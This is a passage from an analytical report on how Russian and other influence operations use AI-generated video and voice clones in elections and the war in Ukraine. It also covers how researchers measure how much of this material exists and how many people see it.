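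A case report also cannot show whether a clip changed votes, and nobody ran a comparison that could show this in any of these elections. The BJP lost in Delhi after using a deepfake, Šimečka lost in Slovakia after one targeted him, and Biden won in New Hampshire after a cloned voice told his supporters to stay at home. Each result could have happened whether the clip changed a few thousand votes or none.

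## Operations that now use synthetic video routinely

Most of the early clips were one-off attempts. By 2025 some operations were routinely making synthetic video, keeping the same method and changing the target from one election to the next. Two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, dominate the public record. Matryoshka produces short fake news reports under the logos of real outlets. Both operations rely on AI, though much of what they publish would not count as a deepfake.

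### Storm-1516: a witness, a document and a news report

A typical Storm-1516 story has someone who claims to have seen or suffered a wrong, a document that seems to confirm it, and a news report that other people can cite. Operators often leave one out.

In one example, on 26 November 2025, a website imitating Britain's Daily Express claimed that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had badly injured an airport worker while flying his private plane at Lydd, in southern England, and had promised him compensation to keep the accident secret. The article included a video of the supposed victim, who called himself James Okafor. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, investigated the story for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. A manager at the airport told them that no such accident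 had happened and that no James Okafor had ever worked there. The article was credited to a real journalist, but she writes for the Daily Mail. Within four days, 1,410 posts had repeated the story, which came out two days before the German parliament passed a budget with more aid for Ukraine. Huet and colleagues don't say whether the man in the video was a hired actor or was generated by software.

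Other stories spread without video, using forged documents instead. In February 2026 a site imitating the French outlet FranceSoir published forged emails in which the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and an associate discussed President Emmanuel Macron's supposed visits to Epstein's Paris home. The story spread in 38,000 posts on X, and the French foreign ministry had to answer it through its rebuttal account.

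The fake news sites became more convincing during 2025. Earlier sites had invented names that sounded like local newspapers. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that treats Storm-1516 and CopyCop as one network, counted at least 200 new sites since March of that year and judged that the network's methods had improved only marginally. But the operators then began copying the names, logos and web addresses of real outlets. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025), NewsGuard found nine such outlets, including The Sun and the investigative group Bellingcat. Between June 2025 and February 2026, the operators also put the bylines of nine real French journalists on false stories.

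Storm-1516 uses AI at several points in this template. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in April 2026, reports that the operators process both sound and pictures with AI. They still use actors as well. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) notes that the same investigation describes videos in which actors pose as whistle-blowers.

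Software can also change an actor's face. In early 2026 the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group, published an interview with an Armenian priest, "Gevorg Khachatryan", who said the authorities had kidnapped and tortured him. The Armenian outlet CivilNet concluded that the makers had manipulated his face with AI. The newsletter gnidaproject, in *Disinformation update*, compared his face with that of "Aziz Yerganian", a non-existent journalist whose articles about Armenia had appeared in Turkish newspapers with a portrait that was probably AI-generated. A commercial face-comparison tool found the two faces practically identical. Both may be based on the same real person, or the operators may have put the journalist's invented face on whoever played the priest. Reusing the face was careless because it connected two stories that otherwise had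 different authors, outlets and subjects.

### Storm-1516's output and targets

Bloomberg has identified more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023. In the first quarter of 2026 the operators produced them at twice the rate of a year earlier, and in late March and early April a new one appeared almost daily.

VIGINUM's older count is consistent with this. It found 77 operations up to early March 2025, or about four a month. If Bloomberg counted in the same way, the operators launched at least 113 more over roughly the next 13 months, or more than eight a month. This is only a rough check, because the two teams may have used different rules for what counts as a separate story. Both also counted stories, and neither figure measures how many contained synthetic video.

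Cheaper production is one possible reason for the increase. The election calendar is another, since Hungary voted in April 2026 and Armenia was due to vote in June. The calendar can't be the whole explanation, because Storm-1516 also tried to influence Germany's election in the first quarter of 2025.

More than 40% of the stories in Bloomberg's count attack Ukraine, many of them by accusing Volodymyr Zelensky of buying something expensive. Another third concern elections elsewhere. NewsGuard counted 11 false claims aimed at the United States in 2024 and one in 2025, while claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 30. Huet and colleagues connect this shift to aid for Ukraine, since American aid almost stopped in 2025 and European military aid grew. Elections could explain part of it, since the United States voted in 2024 and Germany in 2025. But they don't explain why France, which held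 a parliamentary election in 2024, drew more false claims in 2025.

Bloomberg counted several dozen items in Hungary. gnidaproject describes some of those aimed at Péter Magyar, who led the opposition to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and went on to win the election. A fabricated video from about 1 March 2026, probably by Storm-1516, showed Magyar standing up in a church in soiled trousers, supposedly because of drug use. Three weeks later, a clip with Euronews branding and a generated voiceover claimed that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump at a rally, and linked to a copy of the Euronews website. Another tied his party's vice-president to Epstein.

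The Armenian campaigns were simpler. In the winter of 2025–26, the operators claimed, among other things, that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan would remove Mount Ararat from the banknotes, give Turkey the water of the river Aras for 99 years, and lead a pride parade. At least eight of the campaigns that gnidaproject lists from those months used a "video collage", usually with a link to an article in a Turkish outlet. The article was often by Okay Deprem, a real writer whom the newsletter describes as a Russian propagandist. The video illustrated a claim that the article was meant to make credible. An operation can therefore use synthetic media every week without needing a convincing deepfake each time.

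By the summer of 2026, the operators had turned to France's 2027 presidential election. In July, false claims spread about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister. A French security source called this the first such operation against a declared candidate, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 accused of targeting French presidential candidate Édouard Philippe* (2026).

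The next target was Raphaël Glucksmann, a centre-left member of the European Parliament who had not yet decided whether to run. On 4 August he announced that the SGDSN had warned him about a Storm-1516 campaign. According to European Pravda's *How Kremlin is trying to influence the French elections* (2026), the operators had copied the website of the French outlet Blast and used the copy to publish an article accusing his partner, the television journalist Léa Salamé, of trying to bribe other journalists to write favourably about him. The article presented a deepfake video as evidence. It also quoted Edwy Plenel, a well-known French journalist. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reports that Plenel confirmed that the quotation was false and that a video used a fake version of his voice.

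The Glucksmann story shows more local knowledge than the Armenian collages. The operators knew who Glucksmann's partner was, that her profession made the accusation plausible, and whose voice French readers might trust on press ethics. A French official told Huet and colleagues that the operators "know us very well" and read the French press. A voice clone can draw on the opinion listeners already have of the man they think they are hearing, which an anonymous actor can't do.

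Distribution still depends on a few large accounts. One X user, "Johnny Midnight", had more than 630,000 followers and posted almost 60 of the stories Bloomberg counted. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without explanation.

### Matryoshka: real logos and borrowed voices

Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload and Storm-1679, has run since 2023 and makes shorter, simpler material than Storm-1516. An account posts one sentence containing a false claim and tags many news organisations, 16 in one example. The post includes a video or image that copies the design of a real outlet. The operation doesn't build a story over several stages as Storm-1516 does. If a claim fails, it posts another within hours or days.

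Output grew steeply once free AI tools became available. Briefly's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that researchers found 230 separate items between July 2023 and June 2024, then 587 in the eight months to May 2025. The monthly rate nearly quadrupled, which the researchers attributed mainly to consumer AI tools. NewsGuard counted 57 Matryoshka videos about France and Germany in roughly the first eight weeks of 2026, up from 45 in all of 2025.

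The most common synthetic element is the voice. *Stolen voices*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, found that the operators imitated more than 80 organisations in the first three months of 2025. Many of the videos combined real footage with AI-generated speech. The operators often imitated newsrooms, universities and police forces. They also imitated NewsGuard. *Russia’s Latest Target*, by NewsGuard's Maitland and Sadeghi, describes clips with the company's logo that claimed it had uncovered election fraud in Moldova and taken bribes from Moldovan officials.

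The operators have since found a cheap way to use celebrities. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), an ISD investigation of the German campaign, describes how they take a genuine clip from Cameo, a service on which celebrities sell short personal messages to fans. The video opens with the real person talking to the camera, then cuts to stock footage or still pictures while a clone of the person's voice delivers the false message.

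In this construction, the celebrity is off screen when the false words begin, so the operators don't have to match lips to sound, which is the hardest part of a deepfake. The real opening also gives viewers a reason to accept the voice that follows. The operators can reuse one clip many times by replacing the soundtrack. A Cameo video of the actor James Marsters first carried a message against arming Ukraine and later appeared in Germany with the hashtag #TimeToDivideGermany.

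In September 2026, seven weeks before the American midterm elections, the operators impersonated celebrities to attack the Democratic Party. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos supplied by Antibot4Navalny, a group of researchers who track pro-Russian bots. At least eight posts on 11 and 12 September carried two videos each. All the videos had CNN's logo and footage of actors such as Julia Roberts, Christopher Lloyd and Sarah Jessica Parker, who seemed to call Democrats paedophiles and criminals and ask viewers not to vote for them. Most followed one script, in which the celebrity had "learned something" about the party so disturbing that voting for it was impossible.

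The Insider doesn't explain how the operators made the sound. The format closely matches that of the German videos, and Parker had appeared in one of them less than two weeks earlier, so the operators probably attached false speech to real footage.

### Matryoshka in Germany, summer 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on the operation comes from Germany. Maristany de las Casas collected 269 posts on X about the country's September state and municipal elections, published on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September 2026. About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI voiceovers, some imitating public figures and others sounding like newsreaders. The posts attacked the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, as well as the Greens, the Left and the liberal FDP. They did not attack the far-right AfD or the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want to end sanctions on Russia.

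Germany's domestic intelligence agency warned in August that foreign information manipulation was targeting state and local politicians for the first time. Fake reports tied one of them, Left Party candidate Erik Stehr in Saxony-Anhalt, to a murder and to sex parties at a university. Police told DW that he was neither a suspect nor under investigation. Local candidates may be easier to harm than a chancellor because most voters know little about them that would contradict a false report.

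Most of the accusations had already appeared, with different names, in the Hungarian and Armenian campaigns. The operators posted only from Monday to Friday, and 61% of the posts appeared between 3 and 7 p.m. German time. They also made basic mistakes. One post accused one candidate while the attached video accused another. A Spanish post called the FDP the "SvDP", which is the abbreviation of the party's name in Russian.

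Nearly all of the 269 posts were in English, which few voters in Saxony-Anhalt would expect from a German broadcaster. Only seven were in German, although two thirds of the outlets that the operators imitated were German. A few others were in languages such as Portuguese and Korean.

The language makes more sense if the operators are writing for journalists. Matryoshka also emails newsrooms, asking them to fact-check its own fabrications. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* recorded more than 700 such emails between September 2024 and mid-2025. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation by the German newsroom Correctiv, found that the posts themselves reached almost nobody. Experts and the interior ministry told Correctiv that the operators rely on media and politicians to mention the fakes, which gives the claims an audience the bots can't reach.

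This puts newsrooms in an awkward position, as Bernhard admits. Correctiv had received the emails itself, and its article, like those by DW and ISD, added to the coverage that the operators seem to want. But the candidates need somebody to say publicly that the accusations are false. Maristany de las Casas suggests taking advantage of the operators' repetition. A local election office that knows which accusations were used in Hungary can prepare for them before they arrive, and can concentrate its monitoring on weekday afternoons.

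Matryoshka and Storm-1516 overlap enough to confuse specialists. CivilNet, whose logo appeared on a false video about an Armenian abortion ban, attributed the video to Matryoshka, while gnidaproject attributed it to Storm-1516. Both operations now imitate news brands. They differ more clearly in reach, as Huet and colleagues found that Matryoshka's videos typically spread far less than Storm-1516's.

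### Synthetic footage of the war in Ukraine

Some synthetic video about the war still follows the pattern of the 2022 Zelensky clip. In August 2026 NewsGuard reported deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread the videos, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Members of parliament are less famous than a president, so fewer viewers know how they normally look and speak, and their denials attract less attention.

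Recent material more often uses people who don't exist. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) describes an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske into three videos from one week in spring 2026. In the most viewed, with more than 915,000 views on Facebook, an AI-generated soldier says he has not been home for two years and asks what he is fighting for while politicians build "a third house on the French Riviera". In another, with 557,000 views on TikTok, a generated rabbi demands that draft dodgers lose their citizenship because Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians". In the third, a soldier claims that Zelensky will fight until nobody is left.

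LetsData, a Ukrainian analytics company, calls such characters "synthetic authoritative figures". Viewers are supposed to trust the uniform or the religious dress, so the speaker needs no name. As with a stock avatar, the clip impersonates no real person who could come forward to deny it. A fact-checker can look for a unit badge or ask which brigade the man serves in, but an anonymous soldier who complains about politicians is not inherently implausible. Euromaidan Press attributes the videos to Russia based on their themes and on signs of coordinated posting that Ukrainian analysts look for, such as the same clip appearing on dozens of empty accounts at once. It does not identify an account holder or producer.

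Other clips portray Ukraine as losing to a foreign audience. In autumn 2025, TikTok accounts posted AI-generated scenes of Ukrainian troops surrendering in large numbers near Pokrovsk, a city under Russian attack. Most of the videos had captions in foreign languages, according to the government's Center for Countering Disinformation, cited in UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers surrendering*. Ukrinform's *РФ активізує в TikTok ШІ-кампанію, спрямовану на залякування та деморалізацію українців* reports that by September 2026 the center was warning about an AI-generated "Ukrainian blogger" on TikTok whose videos were meant to frighten Ukrainians.

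The Russian army has also used synthetic video to claim towns it did not hold. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report on this from November 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front line, identified 35 videos by Russian units and pro-war bloggers that were probably generated or altered with AI. In one, from the city of Dobropillya, a soldier waves a Russian flag from the window of a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war from open sources, noted that the flag suddenly changes position, as if attached to the pole by its opposite edge. Neither video compression nor a camera fault would produce that. Ukrainian troops still held their lines in Dobropillya nearly three weeks after Vladimir Putin announced its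 capture.

Many of the other clips were worse, with soldiers of impossible proportions and infantry who dissolved into the bushes. One soldier outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz was far too large for the landscape and then vanished. A week later Russia's defence ministry claimed the village, while Ukraine's general staff said the Russian troops were ten kilometres away.

These videos don't fit the definition of an influence operation well, because the ministry reposted several of them under its own name and so did little to conceal who was speaking. Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's geospatial team, thought individual units had made them on their own initiative, though he also saw them as part of a wider effort to make Russian victory look inevitable. Sources told the Financial Times that commanders are under heavy pressure to report advances. A colonel who receives a flag video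 can pass it to a general, who passes it up to the general staff. Russian officers may therefore have been the first people deceived. The newspaper's sources said new orders assumed the army held ground it had never taken or had already lost.

AI is not essential for this either. According to Ukrainian officials, Russian soldiers sometimes slip into the edge of a village in pairs only to film themselves with a flag. The result is a cheapfake, real footage that falsely implies Russian forces control the village, and the two men can be killed making it. Units under pressure may resort to generated video because it avoids that risk.

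### Operations from outside Russia

Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow the Islamic Republic. The accounts dated from 2023, but almost all their activity took place from January 2025 onwards. On 23 June 2025, during its air campaign against Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. The network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate, apparently while the strikes were still going on, and some news organisations showed it as genuine.

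Whoever made the video probably knew about the attack in advance. Citizen Lab considered several explanations and judged that the involvement of an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, was most consistent with the evidence. It did not identify the agency. Ordinary users engaged little with the network, although some posts had tens of thousands of views. Unlike the Russian flag clips, the prison video depicted an event that really happened, so confirming that the prison had been bombed would not have exposed the video as fake.

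Chinese operations have used synthetic video to publish in bulk. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 video essays about China's superiority over the United States in technology and trade when the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed it in 2023. Each video had an AI-generated narrator over stock pictures and clips. The channels were still publishing when Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined them again for Graphika's 2025 study. The channels had accumulated 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. In 2024 Spamouflage, which had earlier bought stock presenters for Wolf News, gave an avatar an identity by using the same generated face for an X account posing as an American and for the narrator of videos about American politics.

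Documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with alleged military links, describe AI systems that profile individual users and write messages for each of them. Graphika had seen no convincing evidence of a campaign that worked this way. The documents may describe what salespeople promise customers, so they are weak evidence of what anyone has deployed.

A set of YouTube channels put cloned voices over still pictures of Arnold Schwarzenegger, Oprah Winfrey, Barack Obama and others to make them seem to praise India's rise. Graphika calls the campaign "pro-India" but doesn't attribute it to the Indian government. The cloned voices were often poor likenesses, yet view counts rose. Famous voices and national pride attract clicks, so a business could also have made the videos for advertising revenue, and nothing in their content rules that out.

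None of the case studies in Graphika's survey concerns an operation run by Iran, Israel or a Western government. This may reflect which countries researchers study as much as which countries use the tools. European agencies and companies with Western clients publish much of the research on influence operations, and they have the most reason to look at Russia and China.

### More speed and volume, but is it still low quality?

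In *Cheap Tricks*, published by Graphika in November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy compared influence operations' use of generative AI with predictions made in January 2023 by specialists from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford. The specialists had expected AI to bring more actors, larger campaigns and more persuasive material. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had increased the speed and scale of operations but had not improved the quality of their content. Operators relied on AI to write and present material and to invent fake people, and produced "improbable, often laughable content" that few real users engaged with.

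Most of the 2026 evidence is consistent with Graphika's case studies. Matryoshka's German campaign closely resembles them, with recycled accusations, wrong party names and German broadcasters speaking English. The flag videos contain errors that an attentive viewer can see without software. Production has become even faster.

Some operations have improved technically. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that published clips about Africa with an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed several times between January and June 2025. For their most elaborate work, the operators generated a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, which they apparently entered into another company's model. The short pieces suit tools that can generate only a brief clip at a time. A small team can repeat this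 process every day, though better production does not by itself bring an audience.

Storm-1516 fits Graphika's description less well. *Cheap Tricks* reports minimal engagement with posts from CopyCop, Storm-1516's network of fake sites, but also cites VIGINUM's view that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if many people see a story but few respond to it, or if bots inflate the view counts. Some stories have reached powerful people. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the false claim that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts with aid money. That story dates from November 2023, before VIGINUM's earliest evidence that the operation used synthetic tools, so its success did not depend on deepfakes.

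The fake soldier videos are a harder exception because they drew high view counts on Facebook and TikTok without showing anyone famous, and analysts found rather subtle faults in them, such as odd blinking and a lack of small facial movements. If the counts are roughly right, these videos reached more people than Matryoshka's celebrity videos did, using a simpler idea and no stolen brand. They also expressed a grievance that many exhausted Ukrainians may already have felt.

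Quality, as Graphika measures it, also matters less for some operations than for others. A Matryoshka clip succeeds if a newspaper writes about it, even to mock it, and a flag video succeeds if a general accepts it. The story about Glucksmann needed a voice that French listeners would take for Plenel's, so the operators took more trouble with it.

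## Counts of how much there is and how many people see it

Case reports show that some operations now make synthetic video every week, but they do not show how much of what people see online is synthetic. To measure that share, researchers have to sample online content and count how much of it is synthetic. Several teams have tried this since 2024, and their results differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

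A count can measure posts, views, people reached or people persuaded. The number of posts shows how active an operation is. The number of views shows how often a platform displayed those posts to people or bots. The number of people reached is usually much lower than the number of views, because one person may see the same clip several times. The number of people persuaded is lower still, and no platform statistic measures it.

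Research on the 2016 American election, before operations used deepfakes, shows how much the number of posts can differ from the number of people who see them. A study in Nature Communications, described by Reason (2023), identified 786,634 Twitter posts from foreign influence accounts, most of them Russian, over about eight months. The researchers estimated which posts had reached Americans who answered their surveys. These people saw far more posts from domestic news media and politicians. The Intercept (2023) quotes the finding that strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the foreign posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

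### AI images in the 2025 Canadian election

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how common synthetic material is among ordinary political posts. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. A detector trained on more than five million real and generated images flagged 5.9% of the collected images, about 11,000, as synthetic. The rate was highest on X (7.9%) and lowest on Bluesky (2.2%).

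The flagged image posts on X received only 0.5% of the views, and each averaged about a seventeenth as many views as other image posts. Politically harmful images accounted for 0.1% of views. An AI model sorted the flagged images by apparent purpose and judged about half of them harmless or unrelated to politics. Realistic pictures resembling news photographs were less common but drew more views than most other political categories, including attacks on politicians.

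On test images from the same posts, the detector caught 77.9% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If *t* is the true share of AI images, the flagged share should be 0.779*t* + 0.008(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives about 6.6% for the whole sample, which supports Livernoche and colleagues' view that their 5.9% is slightly too low. For Bluesky, it gives 1.8%, lower than the 2.2% flagged, and more than a third of the flagged images there would be real. These corrections are rough because the test included only 163 AI images.

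The study is less informative about influence operations. It did not cover video or audio, and many of the non-political "deepfakes" were only logo edits or overlays. The researchers did not check whether the accounts were coordinated. They excluded X accounts with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam, which would also remove many of the throwaway accounts that operations such as Storm-1516 use to publish a clip first.

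### Misleading posts that X's users flagged

Other researchers start with posts already identified as misleading. X lets users write corrections, called Community Notes, and displays a note under a post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the data, so the notes are one of the few large records open to outsiders.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts that received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model classified the notes on 4,577 of these posts, or 5%, as describing AI-generated content. About 37% of the 4,577 posts contained video, which is roughly 1,700 posts in two years, or just under 2% of the full sample.

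The 5% figure is less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts. On average, they agreed with 75% of the model's AI labels, but they also judged 22% of the posts it had labelled as something else to be AI. If those rates held for the full set, the AI share would be about 25%. That estimate isn't reliable either, because the assistants often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

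Drolsbach and Pröllochs also found that AI-generated posts got about 10% more views and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for differences such as follower numbers and media type. According to the abstract, the AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts, but the averages in the paper show more followers for the accounts that posted them (950,660) than for the others (585,671).

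This is compatible with the Canadian finding that AI images got few views, because the two studies compared different sets of posts. The Canadian sample included AI images that almost nobody saw, while a post enters the Community Notes sample only after enough people have noticed it to write and rate a correction. The 91,452 posts in the Community Notes sample had more than 200 billion views in total, an average of over two million each. Most AI-generated posts can therefore get few views while the few that become widely known do slightly better than other popular falsehoods.

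Brookings, a research institute in Washington, used the same source to study the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It analyzed every note users wrote, including those X never displayed. More than 5,000 notes written since the start of the war mentioned AI. Over roughly two months, 7% to 8% of all notes mentioned AI, up from 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

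The search terms were very broad and included "bot", "Gemini", "Claude" and "palm". A note accusing someone of running a bot account would therefore count, and one about Palm Beach might. A note explaining that a video was not made with AI would also count. These terms inflate the total, but they would have inflated the 2024 figure too, so they don't easily explain a fivefold rise. A bigger problem is that suspicion of AI may have grown along with its use. Brookings warns that a mention of AI doesn't prove anyone used it, and that some users were probably dismissing real footage as fake.

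Surprisingly, this broad search found only 1.5% in late 2024, while Drolsbach and Pröllochs found 5% over the two years to January 2025. This is possibly because Drolsbach and Pröllochs counted only posts with helpful notes. People with opposing politics may agree more easily that a picture is fake than that a politician's claim is misleading, which would give AI items a larger share of helpful notes.

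Neither count separates influence operations from people seeking money or attention. X pays some users according to how many views their posts get, so a false video of a missile strike can earn money for someone with no interest in the war. Brookings cites one report that traced a coordinated deepfake campaign to the Iranian regime through identical videos, captions and posting times, but no one has investigated most of the 5,000 notes in this way. Covert campaigns may also be missing from the data. In Bloomberg's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, Stephanie Baker, the reporter behind the outlet's count of Storm-1516 stories, discusses why fact-checkers catch so few of them in real time.

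### Collections of incidents

Some researchers collect individual deepfakes and record the details of each one. A team at Purdue University keeps the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, and codes its entries by hand. The database includes cheapfakes as well as AI-generated images and video. Such a collection is good for comparing targets and techniques but, like the early case reports, can't show how common deepfakes are. Its total also depends on how much time the team has to add cases.

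The best-known analysis of such a collection is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They examined 78 cases that WIRED magazine had gathered from elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the deceptive ones, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed AI videos actually featured a hired actor.

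Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that AI was not the main cause of political misinformation. Their review is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections. It is weaker evidence about the total number of deepfakes that year, and it predates large improvements in video tools.

Later counts show more material. Mentions of AI in Community Notes rose about fivefold between late 2024 and early 2026, and Matryoshka's output also rose steeply. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis, these counts don't assess intent, so they can't show whether half of political deepfakes are still harmless. The Canadian result of 49.4% is similar, but it concerns still images, and its categories describe what a post appears to communicate rather than what its author intended.

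### What the companies disclose

AI companies and platforms hold records that researchers don't have, but the regular threat reports from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not give the share of exposed influence operations that used synthetic video. The figures in these reports are hard to combine.

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, but that total includes scams and hacking. Google reported closing nearly 11,000 accounts in the second quarter of 2025, mostly YouTube channels linked to China. Its bulletins usually describe the language and theme of the videos but not how they were made. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) recorded more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024. That count covers fake content of every kind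 and includes only what Microsoft's analysts found, so better searching could account for some of the growth.

In December 2024, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during that year's major elections. Drolsbach and Pröllochs's figure for X was 5%, but the two can't be compared directly because Meta's figure depends on what professional fact-checkers chose to review, while the X figure depends on what volunteers chose to correct.

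No company can see an operation from start to finish. With the Russian newsreader clips about Africa, OpenAI could read the prompts, the company whose model apparently made the clips could have kept copies, and the social networks knew which accounts posted them. If operators run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company has a record.

Platforms also differ widely in how much they publish about the accounts they remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, compared their reporting. TikTok gave detailed information about covert operations, while X published no updates during the study. Meta reported removals for Facebook but not Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky released only partial annual figures.

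Outside researchers can calculate a rate for one campaign if they collect its posts themselves, as Maristany de las Casas did for Matryoshka's German campaign. Such a rate can't represent all exposed operations, let alone undiscovered ones.

### Open advertising in the 2026 American midterms

Campaigns that advertise openly leave better records because they have to pay for distribution. In November 2026 Nieman Lab reported, citing Poynter, that political advertisers had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that advertisers spent only about $60,000 in 2024. With so small a base, the multiple is not very informative by itself.

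The money was spent on showing the advertisements, and their use of AI was often minor. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Some used AI in place of stock footage, and one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Fortune reported in October that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI.

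These figures cover openly sponsored advertisements, which aren't influence operations, but they give a sense of scale. An American who saw a synthetic political video in autumn 2026 was probably more likely to have seen a campaign's openly sponsored advertisement than a foreign operation's post, although nobody has measured the two audiences in the same way.

### What a view count measures

The view counts on covert posts are much less reliable. In October 2026 Bloomberg found that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The posts belonged to Matryoshka's campaign of false celebrity messages, which by then included Robert De Niro and Cher.

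Some of the numbers appear in The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. Researchers at Antibot4Navalny found that Matryoshka posts jumped to 200,000 views in the first hour and then levelled off. Mother Jones reported that a post of this kind had probably reached only a few thousand X users. If so, the public figure was tens of times too high. A clip shared by real people usually keeps gaining viewers for longer, so a sudden jump and then a plateau is a reason to suspect bots, but the final total alone doesn't show this pattern.

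Inflated counts may help operators by making a clip look popular to ordinary users, persuading a journalist that it is worth covering, or impressing whoever pays for the campaign. They also mislead researchers who use views to decide which operations matter. For example, the high counts for the Ukrainian "soldier" videos would be weaker evidence of how many people watched them if bots had produced some of the views, and no published evidence establishes whether they did.

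Fake engagement is easy to buy. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put non-political posts on seven platforms and spent €252 on ready-made packages of fake engagement. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 fake accounts. Four weeks later, 43% of the fake engagement was still visible on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and 84% on Instagram. Bluesky had removed none of it. VKontakte had deleted 96% of the accounts but left about 70% of the engagement, so a later investigator would still see the inflated counts but could not examine most of the accounts behind them.

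The same team spent another €130 on advertisements placed from fake accounts, which brought 206,234 views. Many of those viewers may have been real, because the platforms' own advertising systems selected who was shown the posts. But a view count doesn't distinguish people who chose to watch or share a clip from people who only had it pass across their screens.

Likes and shares are a partial check on view counts. An operation with millions of views and hardly any reactions probably has a small or indifferent audience. Many reactions are weaker evidence of a real audience, because the sellers of fake views also sell fake reactions. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) describes a Chinese bot network that spread videos resembling Matryoshka's before the 2024 American election. Measuring the audience by shares would have included those bots.

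The number of accounts in a network can mislead in the same way. In 2026 X blamed Chinese bots for stirring up American opposition to data centres. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher examined the accounts and found that most had received no engagement. X had shown that the network existed, but not that it had influenced the dispute.

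### Researchers' loss of access to data

To learn more than a public view count shows, researchers need to know when the views arrived, which accounts shared the post and how those accounts normally behave. Much of this data has become harder to get. After Elon Musk bought X, the company raised the price of its "enterprise" access to $42,000 a month, according to NOTUS's *Political Disinformation Is Getting Harder to Track on Social Media*. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to search public posts. Before the closure, Bret Schafer, who ran a dashboard called Hamilton, told Columbia Journalism Review that his team was already less able to track the volume of posts over time and that he might have to shut the dashboard down.

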